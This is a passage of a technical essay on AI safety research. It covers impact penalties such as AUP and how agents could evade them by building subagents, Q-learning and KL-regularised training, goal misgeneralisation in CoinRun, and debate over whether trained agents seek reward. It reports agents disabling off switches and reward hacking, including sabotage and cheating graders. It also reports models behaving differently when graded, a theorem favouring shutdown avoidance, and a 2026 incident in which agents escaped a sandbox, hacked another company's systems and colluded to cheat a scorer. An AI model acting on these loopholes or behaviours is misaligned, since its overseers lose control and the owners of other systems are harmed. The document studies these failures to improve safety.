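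An idle robot incurs no penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline, so once the subagent is running, the robot can avoid the penalty by standing still, whatever the subagent does. Only building the subagent could incur a penalty, and Armstrong describes a way to avoid that too. The robot assembles the subagent without legs, programs it to stay idle for its first two turns and act freely after that, and attaches the legs last. At every stage, the robot's quickest way to the red button is still to walk there itself, and the idle subagent neither helps nor hinders it. Each step therefore leaves the attainable value the same as a no-op would.

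In a more complicated world, the robot could program the subagent so that, if the robot ever headed for the red button, the subagent would help or obstruct it just enough to keep the robot's attainable value constant. Since the robot never will head for the button, this condition doesn't restrict what the subagent actually does.

Rollouts, which compare the futures that follow from the two states, only partly close this loophole. If the designer rolls out some policy other than inaction, the subagent can behave well as long as the robot follows that policy and do anything it wants otherwise. The robot then frees the subagent by standing still. This trick fails if the designer rolls out inaction, the usual choice, because the robot stands still in both the imagined future and the real one, and the subagent can't tell them apart. Once the subagent exists, the penalty works in effect like one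 whose baseline is inaction since the subagent's creation.

Under an inaction baseline, the outcome depends on which changes in ability the designer penalises. Suppose first that she penalises only gains. The robot starts eight steps from the red button, with an attainable value of 0.430 at γ = 0.9, and must stay at least eight steps away to avoid any penalty. By itself, it would have to take a long winding corridor to the blue button. A subagent can go straight there, past the red button, because the penalty measures what the *robot* could achieve, and the robot is still eight steps away. The robot must build a subagent it does not control, because if it could order the subagent to turn and press the red button, the attainable value would rise to 0.9.

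Armstrong objects to including the subagent's own abilities in the measure because the designer would have to define "subagent" in advance. He adds that the robot could also roll a boulder down the corridor, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if a boulder decided to go south. But a subagent whose program rules out going south cannot go south any more than the boulder can. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that penalising the robot whenever anything else became good at reaching the red button would also give the robot a reason to stop people from becoming good at it.

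The penalty still restricts the subagent somewhat. If the corridor ran over the red button, the robot could earn the auxiliary reward just by waiting for the subagent to arrive, so the robot's attainable value would rise towards 1 and the penalty would rise too. The subagent therefore has to avoid pressing the button, but this limits a powerful agent far less than having to avoid gaining the ability to press it, as the robot must when acting alone.

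Suppose instead that the designer penalises only losses, and that the robot must give up its legs to make the subagent mobile. An independent subagent no longer helps, because the robot can't reach the red button without legs and its attainable value falls to 0. If the subagent presses the button for the robot, the reward is used up and the value still falls to 0. A subagent that obeys orders avoids the penalty, but only because the robot has kept the ability that the penalty was meant to preserve.

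A penalty on all changes combines both conditions, so the robot needs a subagent that it controls just enough. For example, the subagent could stay close to the red button, ready to press it on command, but always take as many turns to reach it as the robot would have needed at the start. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps little cash in his pocket but carries a bank card.

His overall verdicts are these:

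| What the penalty covers | Stepwise inaction | Inaction since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to listed facts about the world, whoever causes them | evaded | holds |
| Losses of the agent's own abilities | evaded | holds |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | evaded | mostly evaded |

The first column applies when there are no rollouts, or when the rollouts use a policy other than inaction. Everything in it fails because an idle robot incurs no penalty. This weakness is separate from the one Armstrong diagnosed. A penalty on listed facts doesn't optimise over the robot's actions and gives it no reason to restrict itself, but under the stepwise baseline the robot can still leave the work to a subagent and stay idle.

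In the second column, relative reachability does well because it penalises losses, and AUP mostly does not because its purpose is to limit gains. But the choices that are safer here have failed other tests. The inaction baseline can make an agent put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and Krakovna's agents disabled their off switch when they were given that baseline and penalised only for losses. No combination in the table does well against all three problems.

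It is less clear how often an agent could meet all the conditions. With thirty auxiliary rewards, the subagent would have to meet thirty conditions, and it might have to compensate the robot for materials used up in building it. Armstrong replies that a powerful agent would also have many more actions to choose from than a robot on a grid. And since doing anything useful in the world probably incurs some penalty, the subagent only has to reduce the total penalty.

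### The agent's own reward as the auxiliary one

Turner accepted that auxiliary rewards leave loopholes and gave an example. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in which the agent is switched on. The agent builds a machine that watches the agent's behaviour and, if the agent ever starts to pursue survival for its own sake, cuts its chances of survival back to what they were. The agent can then gain any amount of power for its task while its measured ability to survive stays the same.

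Turner's remedy was to use the task reward R also as the auxiliary reward. He conjectures that misaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to gain power. An agent gains power to do better at its own goal, so he proposed penalising it for becoming better able to achieve that goal. A device that limited this ability would defeat the purpose of building it.

In the first version of the proposal, the penalty before scaling is

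|Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, ∅)|

where Q* now belongs to the task itself. If a is optimal, Q*(s, a) equals V*(s), and the penalty becomes

V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅)

This is the advantage of acting over doing nothing, which is also what an unpenalised agent loses by idling for one step. The penalty on an optimal action increases with this advantage.

In the example of the robot with the vase and the crate, V* is 0.9 at the start and the no-op is worth 0.81, so driving through the vase has a penalty of 0.09. AUP divides this by the value of the no-op, which gives 0.111. The second move to the goal has the same scaled penalty, so with discounting the short route returns 0.9 − 0.211λ. The long route begins with a move worth less than the no-op, for a scaled penalty of 0.1, followed by three moves with a scaled penalty of 0.111 each. It returns 0.729 − 0.371λ. Because the long route earns less reward and incurs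 a larger penalty, no λ makes the robot go around the vase. The robot breaks the vase if λ is below about 4.26 and stays where it is if λ is higher.

Turner went on to revise the formula. He left out the immediate reward, since the aim was to limit power and not earnings, and dropped the penalty on losses. He also divided by V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅) in place of Q*(s, ∅), so that small gains by an already powerful agent would still count. The final version is

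λ · max(E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)], 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅))

where s′ follows the action and s″ follows the no-op. In his off-switch gridworld, the agent with this penalty disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. The original model-free agent did so up to λ = 1. For the vase, though, the pattern is the same as before. The short route returns 0.9 − 1.11λ and the long route 0.729 − 1.9λ, and the robot switches from breaking the vase to staying at home at λ = 0.81.

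### The dispute over the proposal

Krakovna objected on these grounds. Penalising the agent for its prospects at its own task sets the two parts of the reward against each other, so she expected it either to do nothing or to maximise R, depending on λ. Random auxiliary rewards have some chance of covering things people care about, but the agent's own reward covers only the task, and a designer who had put everything that mattered into it would need no penalty. The new version therefore can't prevent side effects even in principle. She also thought one gridworld was far too little evidence, and suggested a test in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. With a good measure, the agent should put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world at some λ.

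She also doubted that catastrophes have to involve a quest for power. For example, an AI system might have the task of designing viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escaped and killed most people without helping the system design more viruses, the penalty would not count the pandemic, though it would count the system's reading of biology textbooks.

Shah objects to the idea as well as the formula, partly in the discussion of Turner's *Can we get impact measurement right?*. In Turner's account, an agent's power changes when its expectations of what it can achieve change. A perfect optimiser in a deterministic world knows from the start what it will achieve, so by this definition its actions never change its power. Auxiliary rewards avoid this problem because the agent isn't following the best policy for them, so its ability to achieve them can change as it works on something else. Shah considers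 this ability a good, if imperfect, proxy for power, and thinks that using the agent's own reward instead loses most of what makes the proxy good.

He backed this up with a calculation for a simple case, in which the world is deterministic, a no-op changes nothing and the scaling is constant. If the penalty for a step is λ(V*(s′) − V*(s)), the discounted total over an endless run is, apart from a constant,

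λ(1 − γ)(V*(s₁) + γV*(s₂) + γ²V*(s₃) + …)

The agent is in effect penalised on every step for being in a state from which it could do well at its task. Shah compares this to satisficing (settling for a good enough result) and quantilisation (choosing at random from the best few per cent of actions). He would rather use one of those because they are simpler.

Turner replied that the first priority was to keep a system from gaining power over people. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise that breaking vases gets it into trouble, and would avoid breaking them for as long as people had power over it. He agreed that the new penalty was quite wrong for environments such as SafeLife, where the worry is damage to patterns on a grid. His reply answers the complaint about side effects only for systems that people can still punish or correct. It does not address the virus example,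 because a system could release a virus by accident without defying anyone.

Turner also defended the underlying idea separately from his formulas. He argued that a factory manager told to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity seems to understand the instruction. Shah answered that the instruction makes sense only because it names capacity and machines. He couldn't say whether it would allow repairs, longer working hours or a better source of steel, or what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming better able to cure it. Turner answered the point about the perfect optimiser by saying that he meant power as people perceive it, or the opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and use. A large sum of money would count even if the agent had always known it would get it. Shah replied that an instruction to be nice would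 also solve the problem if designers could robustly reward what people perceive as nice. He was more hopeful about formalising power than niceness without reference to people, but thought that his point about the perfect optimiser would then apply again. Turner came to agree with his critics that the formulas did not work as well as he had hoped, though he still suspected that a better one existed.

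The own-reward version does not prevent subagents either. Armstrong supposes that building one takes N turns and is close to the best way to maximise R. The robot designs the subagent to hold the robot back for one turn before starting on the task if it is finished on time, but to start at once if the robot paused for a turn during construction. Continuing to build and pausing then have the same value for R at every turn, so neither incurs a penalty. When the subagent is finished, the robot does nothing for the rest of the run. The subagent can disable the robot, which makes all the robot's actions equivalent, and then maximise R in its place. R can therefore be maximised even if, as Turner had argued, a subagent that kept all the robot's actions about as good as a no-op would ruin the robot's own ability to pursue R.

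Armstrong attributed both this construction and the ban on moving south to the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, which lets it redefine the V* used to compute the penalty. Turner largely agreed. In *Can we get impact measurement right?* he wrote that there was a decent chance no simple and airtight formula for the idea exists.

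## Why a learned policy can differ from the optimum

Armstrong's robots exploit every loophole because he assumes they have the optimal policy for their penalised reward. The thresholds for λ in the two-route example rest on the same assumption. In practice, training has to find the policy, and it may miss the loopholes and much else that an optimal policy would take into account.

### Q-learning and its guarantee

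Q-learning, which Krakovna's and Turner's groups used in their gridworlds, comes with a proof that it reaches the optimum under certain conditions. Chris Watkins introduced it in 1989. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry in its table of estimates:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. The learning rate α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. The bracket is the difference between the estimate from the latest step and the old estimate, so with α = 0.5 the old estimate moves halfway to the new one. This is the Bellman update, except that the agent uses the one next state it observed because it doesn't know the transition probabilities.

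In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan published a proof that, in a finite MDP with bounded rewards and γ below 1, these estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 under two conditions. First, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Second, the learning rates for each entry must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the agent can correct any early error, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that chance fluctuations die out. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the second condition.

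An agent that stops trying other actions can miss the optimal policy, as the two-route robot shows. Let γ be 0.9, α be 0.5 and all estimates start at 0, and suppose someone restores the room before each trip. By chance, the robot takes the long route on its first four trips. The first trip raises only the estimate for the last move, and each later trip carries the increase one move further back. On the fourth trip, the estimate for setting off along the long route rises to about 0.05, while the estimates for all other first moves are still 0. If the robot now always takes the action with the largest estimate, it will keep going round the vase and get a return of 0.729 per trip, without ever discovering that the short route returns 0.9.

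The robot avoids the vase here only because it was trained badly, and random exploration would change that. After five complete trips through the vase, its estimate for the short route would reach 0.731, and from then on its learned policy would be to take that route and break the vase.

The example depends on somebody restoring the room. If nobody does, then once the robot breaks the vase, it can't try any more actions in the states where the vase is whole. The first condition therefore fails for the irreversible changes that an impact penalty is meant to prevent. Simulators can be reset, but training in one helps only if it resembles the house.

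Limited exploration can also keep the robot from finding loopholes. If one of Armstrong's tricks takes 20 exact moves and the robot has five actions, random exploration produces it about once in 95 trillion attempts.

Lack of experience can also make the penalty inaccurate. If the agent has rarely been near a vase, its auxiliary Q-values for breaking the vase and for the no-op may both still be 0, in which case breaking it incurs no AUP penalty.

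Random errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the two true values are equal, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The absolute difference between the estimates is then about 1.13σ on average, so a harmless action incurs a penalty. The no-op incurs none, because the software compares its estimate with itself. Averaging over more auxiliary rewards doesn't remove the penalty on harmless actions, because absolute differences can't cancel. Noisy estimates therefore push the agent towards doing nothing.

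### What a neural network changes

For problems too large for a table, such as the room with twenty vases, researchers use a neural network that estimates Q from a description of the state. Updating the network after one experience also changes its estimates for many other states. This lets the agent handle states it has never seen, but the convergence proof no longer applies.

For example, suppose a network has one adjustable number, w, and estimates the value of one state as w and of the next state as 2w. There is no reward, so both true values are 0. An update in the earlier state moves w towards 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. With α = 0.1, w grows by 8%, and if the agent only makes updates there, w doubles about every nine updates. If a table stored the two values separately, the error would shrink. Practical algorithms have safeguards against this kind of growth, but no general guarantee that the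 result is optimal.

### AUP in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP with neural networks in SafeLife, a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The SafeLife agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Cells next to the agent don't otherwise come to life or die, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

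The agent earns reward for building grey patterns in marked places or, in another task, for removing red cells. The reward ignores green cells. The researchers measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing throughout.

These environments have billions of states, far too many for the random rewards of the gridworlds. Instead, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen it to mean anything. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for it. For the last 3.9 million steps, it trained on the task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. (One task used a longer schedule, and another began with practice on an easier one.)

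The researchers compared this agent with four others:

- PPO had no penalty. Proximal policy optimisation adjusts a network's action probabilities in small steps, and it also trained every other agent except DQN.
- DQN had no penalty either, and used Q-learning with a neural network.
- AUP with a random projection used a random weighting of the shrunken image as its auxiliary reward.
- Naive incurred a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state.

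| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower than PPO's |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same as PPO's |

The naive agent caused fewer side effects than AUP in at least two of the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, but earned less reward in all three. In the task where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward and wandered about, again because of the weakness of the starting-state baseline. The random projection roughly halved side effects in that task and had little effect in the others.

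AUP raised the task reward in two of the four tasks, so PPO without a penalty had not found the optimal policy in those two. That policy would already earn the highest task reward available, and adding a penalty could only lower that reward or leave it unchanged. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty acted like reward shaping and helped the agent learn.

The learned policy also depends on how λ, the weight on the penalty, changes during training, even though the optimal policy at λ = 0.1 is the same whatever λ was earlier. An agent that is penalized heavily before it has learned to earn reward may settle on doing nothing, so the researchers raised λ slowly. When they raised the final λ to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

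Poorly learned auxiliary values probably explain some of the failures. Compressing the image into 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one usually led to more side effects, and the auxiliary rewards built from these larger sets of numbers were harder to learn. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked poorly, although more rewards had helped in the gridworlds. The researchers had no firm explanation for this.

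In the main comparison, the researchers trained and tested the agents on the same eight levels. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. With a new level in every episode, every version of AUP they tried still had fewer side effects than PPO, and one also kept its reward. This is encouraging, but all the levels came from the same generator. The 2026 work on calibrating conservatism doesn't show whether an agent can learn auxiliary values well enough at a larger scale, because it uses scores from other models instead.

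### Staying close to a reference policy

Even perfect training reaches only the optimum of the quantity it maximises, and this may include more than the reward. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often add a penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this training. For a single choice, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

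The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number β (beta) sets how much departing costs. The best policy is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π_ref(a) = Z · π*(a) · exp(−r(a)/β) into the quantity to maximise. The rewards cancel, leaving β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*.

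Suppose the reference policy gives a worse answer (reward 0) with probability 0.9 and a better one (reward 1) with probability 0.1. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739, so the optimal policy gives the better answer 45% of the time.

| β | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.96% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 23% |
| very large | 10% |

A policy that always gave the better answer would earn more reward but score lower on the combined objective. The theorem that there is always an optimal policy with a fixed choice of action in each state doesn't apply here, because the added term depends on the policy's own probabilities as well as on the state and action.

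An impact penalty then changes probabilities gradually instead of switching the agent from one plan to another. We can treat the robot's route as a single choice and suppose that the reference policy takes the short route 90% of the time, the long route 10% of the time and never stays at home. At λ = 0.5, the short route returns 0.4 and the long one 0.629, so an optimal robot without a reference policy goes round the vase. With the reference policy and β = 0.5, the best policy still breaks the vase 85% of the time. The probability of breaking it falls below one half only when λ exceeds about 1.59, and below 1% when λ exceeds about 4.46. At that λ, an optimal robot without a reference policy would stay at home, but this one never does, because an action the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of 0.

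The reference policy can also protect the vase. If it never takes the short route, the agent won't either, however large the task reward is.

Training can reinforce a good answer only if the model produces it. If the starting model gives that answer once in a million attempts, a run of 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of containing it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies this dependence on the starting model by making a model produce an exact sentence either often or almost never before reinforcement learning begins. A cautious way of doing a task may likewise be so rare in the starting model that it never occurs during training, in which case the penalty cannot favour it.

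### The coin at the end of the level

A policy can earn the highest possible reward throughout training and still fail in states that training never reached. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent for 200 million steps on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 for reaching a coin, which lay at the right-hand end next to a wall in all 100,000 training levels.

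The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the reward. This can be worse than getting stuck, because a capable agent can do more harm.

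In the training levels, running right always meant fetching the coin, so the two policies earned the same reward. Running right was practically optimal from every state in training. It is far from optimal in a larger MDP that includes levels with the coin elsewhere, because an optimal policy must also be optimal from the states in those levels.

The agent's two networks learned different substitutes for the coin. The policy network learned to run right. The critic, a second network that PPO trains to estimate values, gave high values to positions at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent went on through it in all 114 cases.

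Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level went for coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the new levels without any reward information. Designers can therefore avoid the failure in this game, at least if they know to separate the coin from the right end of the level.

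In another of the 2021 experiments, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was worth collecting. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

An impact penalty can fail in the same way. Suppose the only fragile things in the training rooms are blue vases. A robot that avoids damage and a robot that avoids blue objects then incur the same penalty in every training room. If training produces the second robot, it will knock over a green lamp in a new house. The penalty would have included the broken lamp, but developers usually stop computing the penalty and updating the policy once they deploy it.

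When two policies earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn. For language models, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats the starting model as a weighted mixture of policies, and training shifts weight towards the policies that earn the most reward on the training tasks. By the formula for π*, the ratio between the weights of two policies with equal training reward stays the same as it was at the start, so more training of the same kind does not favour the careful policy over the other.

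### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner, who had worked on both the power-seeking theorems and AUP, came to doubt that trained agents should be thought of as maximising an objective. In 2021 he told AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, that this seemed an unnatural frame for producing the properties people want. In 2022 he argued that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward.

His argument starts from what reward does in a policy-gradient method such as PPO. In the simplest version, with θ for the network's adjustable numbers and G for the return that followed an action, the update is

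new θ = θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if a high return followed it. Reward determines the size and direction of the change, but the network doesn't need to receive reward as an input or represent it. So the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that the resulting agent wants reward.

This is correct, but most of the earlier results still hold where training is thorough, because an optimal policy is defined by what it does. A robot trained by policy gradient that has learned the two-route room well will break the vase, whether or not it represents reward internally.

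Turner argues that the update strengthens the computations that were active when the agent earned reward. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations are mostly about rubbish and bins. A tendency to act for the sake of reward can grow only if it already contributes to some of the agent's actions. In 2022 he saw no more reason to expect such a tendency early in training than to expect an agent in a blue room to start caring about blue walls.

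This premise is weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since conceded this and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he once did. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that cares mainly about the reward signal.

Turner's argument also relies on limited exploration. Suppose the agent could press the button that delivers its reward. Q-learning with endless exploration would find the button, and an optimal policy would press it. But no real agent tries everything, and an agent that never presses the button gets no update in favour of pressing it. Turner adds that an agent clever enough to understand the button might choose not to press it. If the agent cares about putting rubbish in the bin, pressing the button would train it to care about something else, so less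 rubbish would reach the bin. He acknowledges that the same reasoning could lead the agent to seize the button to protect its present goals.

An agent that plans with a model of the world can predict the reward for pressing the button without ever having pressed it, and choose accordingly. The planning agents in Turner's own gridworlds also chose actions by predicting reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner limited his main claim to policy-gradient methods without a world model. It is unclear how well that description fits a language model that reasons for thousands of words before acting.

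Training favours policies with high reward, but it need not produce agents that seek reward. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything else that goes along with reward, such as reaching the coin or the end of the level. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people care more about food and friends. Selection doesn't rule out reward-seeking either, because reward-seeking also goes along with high reward.

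If Turner is right, a penalty gives an agent cautious habits, which might persist after the penalty is removed. Loopholes would also matter less, because the agent would exploit only those it had stumbled on in training. But an agent that reasons about its own penalty could find loopholes it never encountered in training, which would make Armstrong's examples more relevant again.

### Goals that fit the training

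In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) accept that an agent may not learn the training reward and ask what follows if it learns some other goal, which they represent as a reward function. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions were optimal in all the states it visited during training. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

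They then put the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or continue. The shutdown state gives its reward once and ends the run. The agent can also reach n states, each of which it can visit often enough for the discounted visits to total more than 1. With γ = 0.9, a state in which the agent can stay forever qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away.

Suppose shutdown is optimal under some compatible reward function. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than any of the n states, since the agent receives its reward only once. Swapping its reward with that of one of the n states makes continuing better. The swap affects only states that training never visited, so the new reward function fits the training just as well. The n possible swaps give n different reward functions. So for every compatible reward function that favours shutdown, at least n favour avoiding it, a share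 of at least n/(n + 1). With n = 9, that is at least 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar list the conditions this requires. The agent must learn a goal, training must pick that goal at random from the compatible set, all rewards must be nonnegative, γ must be high, and the agent must be unable to get back from the new state to any state it saw in training. The last condition describes a drastic change of surroundings. The proof relies on a general theorem from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), and that theorem covers many decision rules besides optimal ones.

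The assumption that the reward function is chosen at random seems the weakest, and CoinRun is evidence against it. A reward function drawn at random from the compatible set would assign arbitrary values to the new levels, so agents from separate training runs should have gone in different directions. Instead, they consistently ran to the right. Thorstad's example of the old lady poses the same problem, since a person's values in a new situation resemble her values in familiar ones. The theorem still shows that good behaviour in training is not enough to rule out a goal that favours avoiding shutdown.

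The proof would still hold if training included an impact penalty, because the proof uses only the agent's actions in the training states. A penalty might teach an agent to leave its off switch alone in every training room, but disabling the switch somewhere new could still be optimal under most reward functions compatible with that behaviour. Any argument that the agent would leave the switch alone there too has to rely on how learning generalises.

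### Evidence from recent systems

Language models now often cheat on tasks that software grades, for example by making tests pass without writing a working program. Researchers call this reward hacking. It doesn't settle the dispute about goals, because a model may have learned a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a short account of a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses "reward-seeking" only for behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards.

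Learning to exploit a reward can change a model's broader goals and behaviour, but the effect varies between experiments. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews several of these. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents and real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Preventing the cheating stopped this, as did more varied safety training, or instructions that changed how the model interpreted the cheating. In the review's own experiment, which used only reinforcement learning, models learned to cheat without becoming egregiously misaligned.

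*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether a model follows its grader. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, for an early and a late stage of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training.

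| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader on style during the run, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

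This is strong evidence that trained models take some account of reward, but weaker evidence that they maximise it. The method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. The trend also varied between evaluations, and the study examined training checkpoints, not the finished product. Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking can depend on context. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that the same models, in everyday use, don't behave like agents that always seek reward, though a critic in the discussion considers the evidence for reward-seeking increasingly strong.

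Such dependence on the grader would be a serious problem for an impact penalty, because a model could keep side effects low only when it predicted that the grader would count them. Good results on tests for side effects would then not show how the model behaves when unobserved.

An incident in July 2026 raised similar questions outside a controlled experiment. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to the company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR staff members and Greenblatt, a researcher from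 Redwood, spent at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then worked together for days to make the scorer accept it.

The agents evidently worked hard to score well without doing the task as intended. But scoring well in an evaluation is different from maximising the reward from training, and the agents' behaviour may not have done the latter. The agents could have valued the score itself, or they could have carried over a habit of getting past any check that kept them from finishing a task. Their behaviour would look much the same in either case. The incident also doesn't show that the agents followed an optimal policy for any reward.

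CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's findings adds that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and that the company considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour in such incidents. To find out, they would need access to the training records as well as to the agents' behaviour.
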